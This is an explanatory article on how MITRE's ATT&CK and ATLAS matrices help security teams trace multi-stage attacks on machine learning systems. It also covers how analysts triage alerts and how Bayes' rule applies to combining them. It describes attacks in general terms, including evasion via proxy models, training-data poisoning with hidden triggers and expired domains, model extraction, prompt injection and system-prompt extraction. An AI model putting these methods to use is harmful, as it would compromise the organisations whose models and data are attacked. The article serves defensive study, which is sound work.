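# Tactic-and-technique matrices for tracing multi-stage attacks on machine learning systems

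## What is a tactic-and-technique matrix, and why was one made for machine learning systems?

A tactic-and-technique matrix is a table of the ways attackers break into and misuse computer systems. Each column is a tactic, a goal the attacker has at some point in the attack, such as gaining access or stealing data. The cells under it are techniques, the general methods of reaching that goal. Security teams use these tables to describe an intrusion in terms other teams will recognise, and to work out, from one step they have discovered, what the others may have been. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains the best-known matrix, ATT&CK, a public knowledge base of attacks on conventional computer systems. ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for AI systems.

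Many of the people who use these matrices work in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. The team relies on telemetry, the records that servers, laptops and cloud services produce of their own activity. When a detection rule matches something in those records, it adds an alert (a message that an event may be malicious) to a queue. Analysts investigate the alerts that look serious and close the rest. Much attacker behaviour never triggers an alert, and often it shouldn't. *MITRE ATT&CK: Design and Philosophy* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that prints a machine's network settings. Intruders run it to learn about the network they have entered, but administrators run it all the time to fix connections, so an alert on every run would give analysts far too many to review. Keeping the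 record for later may be enough. But a long attack leaves its traces scattered among alerts and records that raised no alert, with nothing to connect them.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

In ATT&CK, the tactic is the "why" of an action and the technique is the "how". For example, an intruder on a Windows network who wants passwords is pursuing the tactic Credential Access. One technique for this is OS Credential Dumping, which means copying stored credentials out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a narrower form of a technique, such as reading the credentials from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is the exact way someone did this in one attack. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a known intrusion group, using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape the credentials from its memory.

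That one procedure involves three entries in ATT&CK: PowerShell, Process Injection and LSASS Memory. One technique can also serve several tactics. An intruder with a real employee's login can use it to get in, stay in, gain higher privileges or avoid notice. For analysts, mapping means assigning a tactic and a technique to a piece of evidence, and it takes some judgement because of these overlaps.

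"Tactic" is a slightly strange word for a goal, but the usage has stuck. *Just what are "tactics"?*, a blog post on Vulners, calls MITRE's definition "oddly recursive" because it explains tactics as "tactical" goals.

### A machine learning system as an attacker meets it

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that programmers write. These examples, called training data, sit in databases or file stores, and some may come from the public internet or from users. A training pipeline is the software that cleans the data and fits a model to them. The model is essentially a large file of numbers, and the organisation keeps successive versions of it in a model registry. Customers, and sometimes anyone who signs up, use the model through a serving interface, usually an API that takes inputs from other programs and returns predictions.

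All of this runs on ordinary servers under ordinary user accounts. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells security reviewers to include the training data stores and the systems that host them. The 2026 data file of MITRE's *ATLAS* lists model registries, notebooks and training pipelines among the places an intruder may move to once inside.

Four attacks on such systems come up again and again:

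- Evasion: the attacker gives a trained model an input altered so that the model gets it wrong, for instance a malicious file reworked until a malware detector passes it.
- Poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data or their labels, so that the finished model carries a weakness to exploit later. A common form is a hidden trigger that makes the model err whenever it appears in an input.
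- Model extraction: the attacker queries a model through its interface and uses the answers to build a copy. MITRE's matrices have also called this model stealing.
- Prompt injection: the attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input such as a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data strictly separate. A language model receives both as natural language, which is why Infosecurity Magazine considers it unlikely that anyone can fully mitigate prompt injection.

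### From the kill chain to ATT&CK

The idea of tracing an attack through stages came into network defence largely from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns and Intrusion Kill Chains*, written by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of Lockheed Martin in 2011, describes well-resourced intruders who kept coming back over several years. It argues that defenders should study each intrusion as a progression, which it calls a "kill chain", a term from military targeting doctrine. The chain has seven phases. The attacker researches the target (reconnaissance), packs an exploit and a remote-access tool into a deliverable file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), gets the code to run (exploitation), installs a backdoor (installation) and opens a channel to it from outside (command and control). Only then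 can the attacker pursue their original goal (actions on objectives).

The attacker has to get through every phase in a fixed order. This is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that a single working defence anywhere along the chain defeats the attack. For tracing, it matters more that when a rule catches the intruder at command and control, analysts can assume that the five earlier phases have already succeeded and look for what those phases left behind. Hutchins and colleagues insisted on this search because a team that cannot reconstruct how the file arrived cannot block the next one.

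They illustrated this with three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery and found a previously unknown exploit in the process. In March the attackers reused the exploit but changed the packaging and delivery route, which got them past the earlier detections, but another defence stopped them. By June the defenders had layered detections and mitigations from weaponization to command and control. The example comes from the people who devised the model, and it explains their reasoning well but gives little evidence of how often the method works.

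Seven phases are also rather coarse. An analyst who knows that an intruder has reached "installation" still doesn't know which of many ways of keeping a foothold to search for. The paper included a matrix of defences (patches, firewalls, intrusion detectors) for each phase, but nobody had yet listed attackers' methods in the same detail.

MITRE was already familiar with the kill chain when it built ATT&CK, a model of intruder behaviour. MITRE (2012) had advised defenders to analyse threats along the entire chain and correlate the results. MITRE also needed a list of intruder behaviours for its own research. In a research environment called FMX, a heavily monitored part of MITRE's corporate network, one team imitated known intruders while another tried to detect them, and both teams needed to work from the same list. According to Strom and colleagues, MITRE made the first ATT&CK model in September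 2013, mostly for Windows networks and for what happens after the break-in. It published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

ATT&CK added a level of detail between the phases of an attack and particular pieces of malware, along with documented examples of real groups using each technique. MITRE later extended it to Mac and Linux machines, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems.

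ATT&CK also dropped the fixed order, although its table starts with reconnaissance on the left and ends with damage on the right. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the tactics as unordered and adds that an intrusion may not include all of them, because attackers change goals as they go. The drawback is that an analyst who finds a late phase can't deduce that the earlier ones took place, as they could with a kill chain. The matrix only lists things that may have happened, and the analyst has to check the records for each.

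### Why ATT&CK alone was not enough

In model extraction, an attacker opens an account with a company that sells access to a model, sends the model a large number of inputs and trains a copy on the answers. The attacker breaks into no machine, installs no malware and steals no password, and the company's servers work as intended. This is hard to place on the kill chain, because Hutchins and colleagues treat an intrusion as, in essence, a payload that breaches a trusted boundary. It is similarly hard to place in ATT&CK, because Strom and colleagues say ATT&CK covers how external adversaries compromise computer networks and operate inside them, and an attacker who only sends queries as a customer does neither.

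In its notes to the first machine learning matrix, MITRE explained that attacks on machine learning systems differ from conventional attacks in the kind of weakness they exploit. Conventional vulnerabilities are tied to specific software or hardware, whereas evasion and poisoning exploit inherent limitations of the learning algorithms. Attackers can therefore use data itself to attack a system, and there may be no faulty component for a vendor to repair.

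Attacks on machine learning systems can also involve conventional techniques. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) describes an exercise by a Microsoft Azure security team. The team gathered public information about a target model, then used a valid account to obtain the model and its training data. It then looked for inputs that the model would get wrong and used them to develop attacks on the public API. ATT&CK covers the use of a valid account, but it had no good place for the work on the model. An analyst would have needed both ATT&CK and a vocabulary for attacks on models to trace the whole attack.

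Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) makes the point more generally. In Microsoft's experience, attackers combined phishing and lateral movement (moving between machines in a network) with techniques specific to machine learning. Microsoft also found that stealing a model was a step towards evading it, not the final goal. It published no counts for either observation, so both are best treated as a practitioner's report.

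### The 2020 matrix and ATLAS

In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They kept the ATT&CK layout because security analysts already knew it. In a survey by the University of California, Berkeley and the security company McAfee, more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*.

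MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020) has seven columns. Techniques taken directly from ATT&CK, such as phishing, are shown in white, and those specific to machine learning are in orange. The column headings are ATT&CK terms with a narrower meaning, so "persistence" refers to persistence in the machine learning subsystem. MITRE included only known attacks, prescribed no definitive defences and warned readers against using the table to prioritise risks.

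The 2020 table also shows that an attack need not follow the order of the columns. Model stealing is in the Exfiltration column, second from the right. Evasion is in the columns on either side of it, Defense Evasion to the left and Impact to the right. An attacker who copies a malware detector, uses the copy to find out what the detector misses, and then slips a file past the original moves backwards from Exfiltration to Defense Evasion.

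The stated reason for the project was that companies were unprepared. In Microsoft's survey, 25 of 28 businesses reported that they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Eidson's *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* later gave a figure of 89 percent of organisations, citing a 2020 Microsoft report. Since 25 of 28 is also 89 percent, both figures may come from the same survey. If they do, the percentage obscures how small the sample was.

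In spring 2021 more organisations joined, including McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, and the group released version 2.0 under the name ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). According to Eidson, the new version added case studies and an interactive format that linked them to the matrix. By October 2021, ATLAS had 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, along with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies (MITRE, 2021).

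In the current data file, too, all but two of the tactics have an ATT&CK counterpart. MITRE created those two in May 2021. One is AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a model, for example by training a stand-in to practise on. The other is AI Model Access, and MITRE notes in its definition that a model may be open to the public through an API. This tactic gives the matrix a column for the first step of an attack in which a customer secretly copies a model.

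### What a matrix is not

ATLAS is one of several frameworks for AI security, and people confuse them, partly because the labels are used loosely (Infosecurity Magazine calls ATLAS a taxonomy). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available sources into those that cover vulnerabilities, past incidents or adversary behaviour, and puts ATLAS in the last group.

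A ranked risk list, such as the Top 10 for language model applications from the software security foundation OWASP, gives developers the most serious risks in order of priority. An attack taxonomy organises concepts. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2024) presents the taxonomy from NIST, the American standards institute (document AI 100-2). This taxonomy arranges attacks by type of learning method, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised in 1999, is a method for engineers to go through a system at the design stage and ask where somebody could, for example, fake an identity or tamper with data.

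Poisoning could appear under any of these headings. But an investigator with a corrupted training set needs to know how someone got write access to it and what they did afterwards. Listing poisoning in the same table as the stolen password helps answer those questions.

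## What does the ATLAS matrix contain, and what is it based on?

MITRE distributes ATLAS as both a website and a data file. Release 2026.07 of the file, whose newest entries date from 31 July 2026, has 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 227 techniques in ATT&CK's matrix for company networks, more than twice as many as in ATLAS. ATLAS has about as many techniques as ATT&CK had when MITRE first published it in 2015, which was 96.

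### The sixteen tactics

Fourteen of the tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK, but MITRE has adapted most of the definitions to AI systems.

Reconnaissance and Resource Development cover the attacker's preparations. The attacker finds out which models an organisation uses, often from its own research papers and engineering blogs, and then obtains accounts, computing power or data. Some of this is hard to recognise as part of an attack. For example, large training sets often circulate as lists of web addresses for the items. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and put poisoned examples at the old addresses.

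Another six tactics cover gaining and keeping access: Initial Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Credential Access and Defense Evasion. Execution includes running code hidden in a model file, because some model formats can run commands when a program opens them. Persistence includes leaving behind poisoned training data or a manipulated model. This complicates the clean-up after an intrusion, because a team can reset every password and still be running a model that contains the attacker's trigger. MITRE defines Defense Evasion narrowly, as avoiding detection by security software that uses AI, such as a malware detector.

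Once inside, the intruder looks around (Discovery), moves between systems (Lateral Movement), gathers models and data (Collection) and sends instructions to the machines they control (Command and Control). Exfiltration is the theft of those models and data. Impact covers any damage, including damage that leaves the system working. For example, an attacker can flood a detector with junk inputs so that analysts waste time on false detections, or send expensive queries to run up the victim's cloud bill.

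### The two tactics that ATT&CK lacks

AI Model Access is about reaching the model, which may or may not involve breaking into anything. Four techniques correspond to the levels of access in MITRE's definition:

- AI Model Inference API Access: the attacker sends inputs to the model and reads its answers, often as a legitimate customer.
- AI-Enabled Product or Service: the attacker uses a product that has a model somewhere inside it, and learns about the model from how the product behaves.
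- Physical Environment Access: the attacker changes what the model's sensors pick up, for instance by placing a printed pattern in front of a camera.
- Full AI Model Access: the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can experiment on a copy.

The level of access largely determines what the attacker can do next. An attacker with the full model can calculate offline how to change an input so that the model gets it wrong. With only the API, they have to search for a working input by querying the model. MITRE notes that this takes more queries and generally works less well, and that the victim may be monitoring the API. Attackers can change levels during an attack, for example by starting as a customer and later stealing the model file, so an investigator may need to fill in this column more than once for the same attack.

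AI Attack Staging means tailoring an attack to a particular model. Suppose the target is a malware detector behind an API. The attacker sends it many files and records its verdicts, then uses these as labels to train a second model, called a proxy. The attacker has full access to the proxy, so they can work out which changes to a malicious file will get it past the proxy. If the proxy is similar enough to the target, the changed file will probably get past the target too, which the attacker can check with a few queries.

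In ATLAS, the staging steps are Create Proxy AI Model, Craft Adversarial Data and Verify Attack. MITRE also counts poisoning the target model as staging. Attackers can do much of this work on their own machines, and MITRE warns that such techniques are difficult to mitigate. An analyst may see a burst of queries in March and a successful evasion in May, with nothing in between. For tracing, the staging column is useful mainly as a reminder that the attacker may have kept working during such a gap.

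The example also shows how much a label depends on the attacker's purpose. Querying a model is labeled Train Proxy via Replication if the attacker wants to build a proxy, and Extract AI Model if the attacker wants to steal a copy. MITRE describes the two techniques in almost the same words, and the queries could be identical. The techniques differ in what the attacker does with the copy, which an analyst may only learn much later.

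### Lateral Movement, a late addition

MITRE added the current Lateral Movement tactic in October 2025. It covers an intruder's movement from, for example, an employee's laptop to the systems that hold and train the models. MITRE names model registries, notebooks, training pipelines, experiment trackers (which record training runs) and vector databases (where a language model can look up documents). It also names AI agents, which take actions through tools, because they commonly have more permissions than an ordinary user account.

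On the same day, MITRE added Use Alternate Authentication Material, a technique for moving between systems with something other than a password. Programs that use an AI service usually identify themselves with an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. An intruder who copies the token can make requests as that program. This is an old problem in cloud services, and ATT&CK has the same technique. But stealing a model from a company's own registry may well involve such a step, and without the column an analyst would have had to record it using ATT&CK.

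### What one entry contains

Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), the use of somebody's real login, is a typical technique entry. A sub-technique adds three digits to its parent's identifier, as in AML.T0024.002 for Extract AI Model.

According to the description, attackers may use passwords or API keys to reach further models and data, or even to alter a model in production. Many descriptions connect one technique to others in this way, which helps investigators decide what to search for next.

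A "platforms" field gives the types of system that a technique applies to. The four possible values are Predictive AI (models that classify or score things), Generative AI (models that produce text or images), Agentic AI, and Enterprise, which seems to mean ordinary company systems. Valid Accounts is listed only under Enterprise. Evading a classifier was a central concern of the 2020 matrix, but only three of the 101 techniques now apply exclusively to predictive models. Another 34 apply only to generative or agentic systems, and 32 only to Enterprise.

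The next field links the technique to ATT&CK, where Valid Accounts is T1078. Of the 101 techniques, 28 have such a link. The other 73 include some that security teams already know, such as Reverse Shell, a standard way of controlling a hacked machine. Some of the links look wrong. Exploitation for Credential Access and Exploitation for Defense Evasion both point to T1211, although they serve different goals. AI Service Proxies, which covers buying resold access to AI models, has the same ATT&CK number as a technique for renting serverless cloud infrastructure. Software that uses this field to translate ATLAS labels into ATT&CK labels will probably make some mistakes.

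The last important field is maturity, which is Realized for Valid Accounts. The entry has no field for how to detect the technique. By comparison, MITRE reported that ATT&CK had 703 detection strategies for company networks in October 2026.

### What the maturity grades mean

MITRE introduced three grades in September 2025 to record the evidence behind each technique, and its *Updates* (2025) defines them. Feasible means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. Demonstrated means it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or red team exercise (where a friendly team plays the attacker). Realized means a real attacker has used it in an incident targeting an AI system.

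| | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 5 | 51 | 45 | 101 |
| Sub-techniques | 13 | 41 | 23 | 77 |

MITRE records no use by a real attacker for slightly more than half of the techniques. Much of ATLAS therefore describes what attackers could do rather than what they are known to have done. This isn't a reason to ignore these techniques, especially as attacks using some of them would be hard to notice.

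The evidence is somewhat better for conventional techniques. Of the 28 techniques with an ATT&CK link, 16 are Realized, compared with 29 of the other 73. The comparison is rough, because some of the 73 are conventional too.

One incident is enough for a technique to be graded Realized, so the grade doesn't show how common the technique is. A parent technique's grade can also hide large differences among its sub-techniques. Exfiltration via AI Inference API and its sub-technique Extract AI Model are both Realized, but the other two sub-techniques, which recover information about the training data, are only Feasible.

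MITRE doesn't always apply the grades consistently. It grades Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as Feasible, yet the entry cites a list of reported cases, including one in which the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million. Obtaining a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a language model) appears twice, once as Feasible and once as Demonstrated. Generate Malicious Commands is graded Realized, apparently because the intrusion group APT28 used a language model as a tool in one of its campaigns. The entry doesn't mention an AI system among the targets.

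The ATLAS website now has a filter for the grades, which Cunningham and Dotter (2026) present as a way to prioritise threats in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. Given these inconsistencies, a team would do well to read an entry before filtering it out.

### Where the evidence comes from

Only 16 of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques cite their evidence directly in a list of references, and only five of the 45 Realized techniques do. The sources are mostly blog posts by security companies, notices from software vendors, research papers and entries in public incident databases.

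An ATLAS case study breaks one attack into steps and assigns a technique to each. Since October 2021, technique pages have shown examples from these steps, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021). Readers can therefore go from a general method to a procedure that somebody carried out.

The case studies include both real incidents and exercises. One covers LLM Jacking, in which criminals break into customers' accounts with AI services and resell the access, and another covers Microsoft's exercise against its own Azure service. *MITRE ATLAS*, a third-party summary page, describes the case studies as documenting real-world incidents, which overlooks the exercises. Both kinds are useful for learning how the steps of an attack connect, but only the incidents are evidence of what attackers choose to do. MITRE's release notes give the total number of case studies but not the number of each kind,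 so readers can't tell from the total how much of ATLAS is based on real attacks.

Much of the recent material in ATLAS comes from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up with its member organisations in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter list 16 participants, including Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Fortinet, and several large banks. They reported that by April 2026 the project had helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It had also produced the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new incidents quickly, and begun work on code that lets defenders rehearse attacks such as prompt injection against a company chatbot.

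These organisations use AI heavily and are in a good position to see attacks on it. But ATLAS will reflect what they see and are willing to share. A technique may be missing because it is rare, or because its victims have not noticed it or not reported it. The number of entries under a tactic is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers pursue it.

### How ATLAS has grown

MITRE's *June 2021* (2021) gives the totals at the launch of the ATLAS website. The table sets them beside later releases.

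| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (data version 2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| October 2021 (2.2.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 (2026.07) | 16 | 101 | 77 | not counted |

ATLAS has the same number of tactics now as in 2021, but the set has changed. In 2021 it imported 14 tactics from ATT&CK. The creation dates in the current file suggest that MITRE later replaced them with its own versions: ten in January 2022, Privilege Escalation and Credential Access in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement last.

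The totals for September 2025 may be slightly too low. According to the creation dates, 73 of today's techniques already existed at the end of that month, seven more than MITRE reported. MITRE added seven new techniques in that release, so it may have left them out of the total. Third-party totals need at least as much caution. *MITRE ATLAS* gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0, which a reader could easily mistake for the current figures.

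On either count, most of the growth is recent. MITRE created 55 of the 101 techniques in March 2025 or later, many of them for language models and AI agents. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases.

Frequent updates help defenders keep up with new attacks, but they make coverage harder to compare over time. A team with one detection rule for each of 30 techniques could have covered all of ATLAS in 2021. The same number of rules would now cover less than a third of it, even if the team's defences were no worse. Identifiers also change, so an old one may not match anything in the current file. Fifteen numbers between AML.T0000 and AML.T0115 are no longer in use or never were.

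### Attacks on models that have no entry of their own

ATLAS covers attacks on the model itself in less detail than its size might suggest. It either merges into broader techniques or leaves out several types of attack that researchers distinguish.

In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person uses a model to infer a sensitive one, such as a diagnosis. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training set as a whole, such as what share of the patients in it were women. ATLAS has no technique by either name. Its sub-technique Invert AI Model, which covers reconstructing sensitive features of the training data, is close to attribute inference. Property inference falls under Infer Training Data Membership, because MITRE's description of that sub-technique also includes "global characteristics" of the data. ATLAS rates both sub-techniques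 as only Feasible.

ATLAS only partly covers prompt stealing. Its technique Extract LLM System Prompt covers only the operator's instructions, but prompt stealing can also mean reconstructing a user's prompt from a model's output, such as a generated image. ATLAS has no entry for adversarial fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a finished model a little further to remove its safeguards or plant new behaviour, though the descriptions of Poison AI Model and LLM Jailbreak mention it.

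The clearest omission is Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same row of memory cells over and over until electrical interference flips bits in a neighbouring row. If a model's parameters are stored there, the flipped bits can change its behaviour. An analyst could record the result as Poison AI Model, which includes direct changes to a model's parameters, but ATLAS has no technique that describes how the attacker made those changes. Its Hardware entry is about tampering with the supply chain.

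These gaps probably matter less in most investigations than the conventional steps around them. They are a bigger problem for a privacy team, which would have to give quite different leaks of training data the same label.

### Drifting apart from ATT&CK

ATLAS and ATT&CK are linked, but MITRE updates them on separate schedules. In April 2026, version 19 of ATT&CK split the Defense Evasion tactic for company networks into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month. ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic three months later, in release 2026.07.

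An analyst who traces an attack across both matrices now has to reconcile them. Judging by the names, disguising a malicious file belongs under Stealth in ATT&CK, and switching off a security tool belongs under Defense Impairment. ATLAS would put both under Defense Evasion. Software can't convert that label to the new ATT&CK terms from the label alone, because the right term depends on what the intruder did. An attack that included both actions would also count as one tactic in ATLAS but two in ATT&CK.

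The overlap between the matrices is growing. Version 20 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released in October 2026, added techniques that focus on AI or use it. A team that labels its evidence with both matrices should therefore record which release of each it used.

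## Why is a long attack hard to see in a flat alert log?

Before analysts can place evidence in a matrix, they have to notice which pieces belong together. A flat alert log lists alerts by time or severity without linking them, so it gives analysts little help. Suppose an intruder has a data scientist's password. They log in from a new laptop on Monday, read an unusual amount of training data on Thursday, and download a model from the model registry a week later. Each step might raise a minor alert, but the three alerts could be thousands of lines apart, and each has an obvious innocent explanation. An analyst who judges them separately could reasonably close all three.

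The research on this problem comes from conventional networks, so the numbers may not apply to machine learning systems, although the arithmetic is the same.

### One alert at a time

In many security operations centres, junior (tier 1) analysts see the alerts first. They take one from the queue, decide whether it could be a real attack, and either close it or pass it to a more senior colleague. They do most of this in a SIEM, a system that collects logs and alerts from across the network. In *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 people who work in such centres. Of these, 47% processed alerts by severity rating, and 58% used their knowledge of normal activity on the network. Some centres also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which gives them little reason to look beyond the alert they are working on.

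*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process* (Kersten, Beelen and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts at a commercial centre switched back and forth between screens and often relied on assumptions without considering all the relevant evidence. Five analysts thought aloud during 400 investigations, with two analysts investigating each of 200 alerts. Most were real alerts from the centre's customers, but 22 came from ten attacks that the researchers had replayed into its sensors. All five analysts were interns with about three months' experience, so senior staff may well do better.

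Kersten and colleagues compare this with an ideal four-step procedure. The analyst checks that the alert matters to the customer, looks for related alerts, finds out what the affected machine normally does, and only then examines the evidence of an attack. In an earlier evaluation, junior analysts who followed the procedure had 167% higher odds of classifying an alert correctly. It's unclear how much of this gain came from the search for related alerts.

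*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, offers a hint that looking for related patterns matters. In the study, 12 analysts at a European security operations centre had half an hour to judge six real cases from the centre's records. They gave the right verdict 60 times out of 72, but correctly explained only 22 of those verdicts. The three best performers looked for related patterns instead of isolated events, although they also had other good habits, such as checking what each machine was for.

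The poor explanations are a particular problem for tracing. If an analyst closes an alert because it "feels normal", the ticket contains nothing useful for a colleague who finds the attacker's next step a week later.

### How many alerts there are

Estimates of alert volume vary enormously. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives a median of roughly 100 alerts per organisation per day and close to 1,000 in the largest environments, but also cites reports of well over ten thousand. In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of participants received fewer than 5,000 a day, and some received more than 100,000. The estimates probably differ partly because some people count every alert from every tool, while others count only those that reach an analyst after software has filtered and combined them. Averages can also mislead because, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*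 (2026), the most serious failures come from sudden surges in alerts rather than the usual daily load.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues give the most detailed count, based on 115 million network alerts from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, though since 2020 software has handled some of them automatically, for instance by blocking an address. Only 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed attempts.

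Another 49% were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity was legitimate. The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* is one lead analyst's estimate, from interviews with 21 staff at seven centres, most of them in the UK. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these "false positives" were benign triggers. One interviewee had a customer that sold a "drop table", apparently a piece of furniture, and every sale set off an alert for SQL injection because "drop table" is also a database command. He couldn't switch the rule off, since it might also catch a real attack.

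Machine learning teams can expect many alerts from harmless activity. For example, a scheduled retraining job reads the whole training set and writes a new model to the registry. A rule for detecting data theft could easily match the read, and a rule for detecting model tampering could easily match the write.

Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, interviewed 18 SOC staff, who didn't consider false positives a significant issue but did worry about the volume of alerts that nobody had filtered or connected. Benign triggers may explain this, since analysts can be satisfied with a rule's accuracy and still have far too many alerts to read.

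*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports that rules matching a general characteristic of malicious behaviour, which people write to try to catch more variants, create significantly more work for analysts. More specific rules would reduce that work but may miss some attacks.

Even the alerts from a real attack can obscure its important steps. In November 2021, an attacker connected to a misconfigured database at the Illinois centre at 03:42 and downloaded three files onto the server two minutes later. They then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The timeline by Yang and colleagues shows about 1,100 alerts, including 1,069 for the same kind of login attempt. Almost all describe what the server did after the break-in, and none marks the database connection or the download. Someone reading the log would see a long run of nearly identical lines and still have to work out how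 the attack started.

Four of the 11 successful attacks at the centre during those four years could not have been detected from the network alerts, however well those alerts were sorted. Alerts from the individual machines may have revealed some of the four, but the researchers had no access to them.

### What one alert proves

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alerts. People tend to overlook this when they judge a positive result, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied the idea to network defence in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them malicious. If a detector caught every attack and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two-thirds of its alarms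 to be real, it could raise a false alarm on only one harmless event in 100,000.

Axelsson made clear that the figures were assumptions and that the result depends on the unit of analysis. He counted ten log records as one event. For an attack that lasts days, a more useful unit is the account-day, which covers everything one account does in one day.

Bayes' rule shows how much an alert should change an analyst's mind. It is easiest to use with odds:

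odds of attack after the alert = odds before × (chance of the alert if malicious ÷ chance of the alert if harmless)

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 account-days is malicious, and that a rule fires on 90% of malicious account-days and 0.1% of harmless ones. Such a rule would be very good, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 99,999, and an alert raises them to about 1 to 111, or a 0.9% chance.

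If a company has 1,000 accounts and one malicious account-day in 100 days, the rule will probably catch it, but it will also fire on about 100 harmless account-days. An analyst who closes every alert from this rule without reading it will be right 99% of the time, which makes it easy to learn the wrong habit. Axelsson suspected that operators would lose faith in a detector even if half of its alarms were real, although he based this on studies of power stations and other industrial plants. Two decades later, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base-rate problem among the main causes of alert fatigue, in which analysts faced with too many alerts leave some uninvestigated or judge them less well.

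### What a second alert adds

Now suppose that a different, equally good rule fires on the same account-day. If the two alerts are independent, meaning that the first doesn't change the probability of the second once we know whether the account-day is malicious, the odds of an attack rise by another factor of 900. They are now about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Analysts would close either alert if they saw it alone, but the two together are strong evidence of an attack.

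But the alerts may not be independent. Suppose the first rule flags unusually large reads of training data and the second flags unexpected changes in the model registry. A retraining job triggers both. If the second rule fires on 30% of the harmless account-days that set off the first, its likelihood ratio is only 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. The chance of an attack then rises from 0.9% to 2.6%.

The table shows both cases for 100,000 account-days. The fractions are long-run averages.

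| Alerts on the account-day | Malicious | Harmless | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 1 | 99,999 | 0.001% |
| First alert | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| First alert and an independent second | 0.81 | 0.1 | 89% |
| First alert and a second that often has the same harmless cause | 0.81 | 30 | 2.6% |

The second rule is equally likely to catch the attacker in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often harmless activity sets off both rules. When analysts join alerts, they should therefore look for ones that could belong to the same attack but that no single ordinary event would explain together.

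Many alerts can share one harmless cause. In one of the six cases that Moosmann and colleagues used, all 15 alerts came from a scheduled vulnerability scan. It was the only case that all 12 analysts got right, because the centre's list of machines identified the source as the scanner. Once they knew the common cause, they could dismiss all 15 alerts together.

However, a team that joins alerts and investigates only when both rules fire will catch 81% of malicious account-days instead of 90%. It is usually safer to use the second alert to raise a case's priority than to require it before investigating.

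### When one alert is enough

A single alert can be specific enough to identify an attack. In the example above, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 to make an attack as likely as not. A rule that catches 90% of malicious account-days could then fire on only nine in every million harmless account-days. This is a strict requirement, but some rules probably meet it, especially those that recognise a known piece of malware. In another of Moosmann and colleagues' cases, security software had quarantined a malicious PowerShell script. There was one alert, and ten of the 12 analysts classified it correctly.

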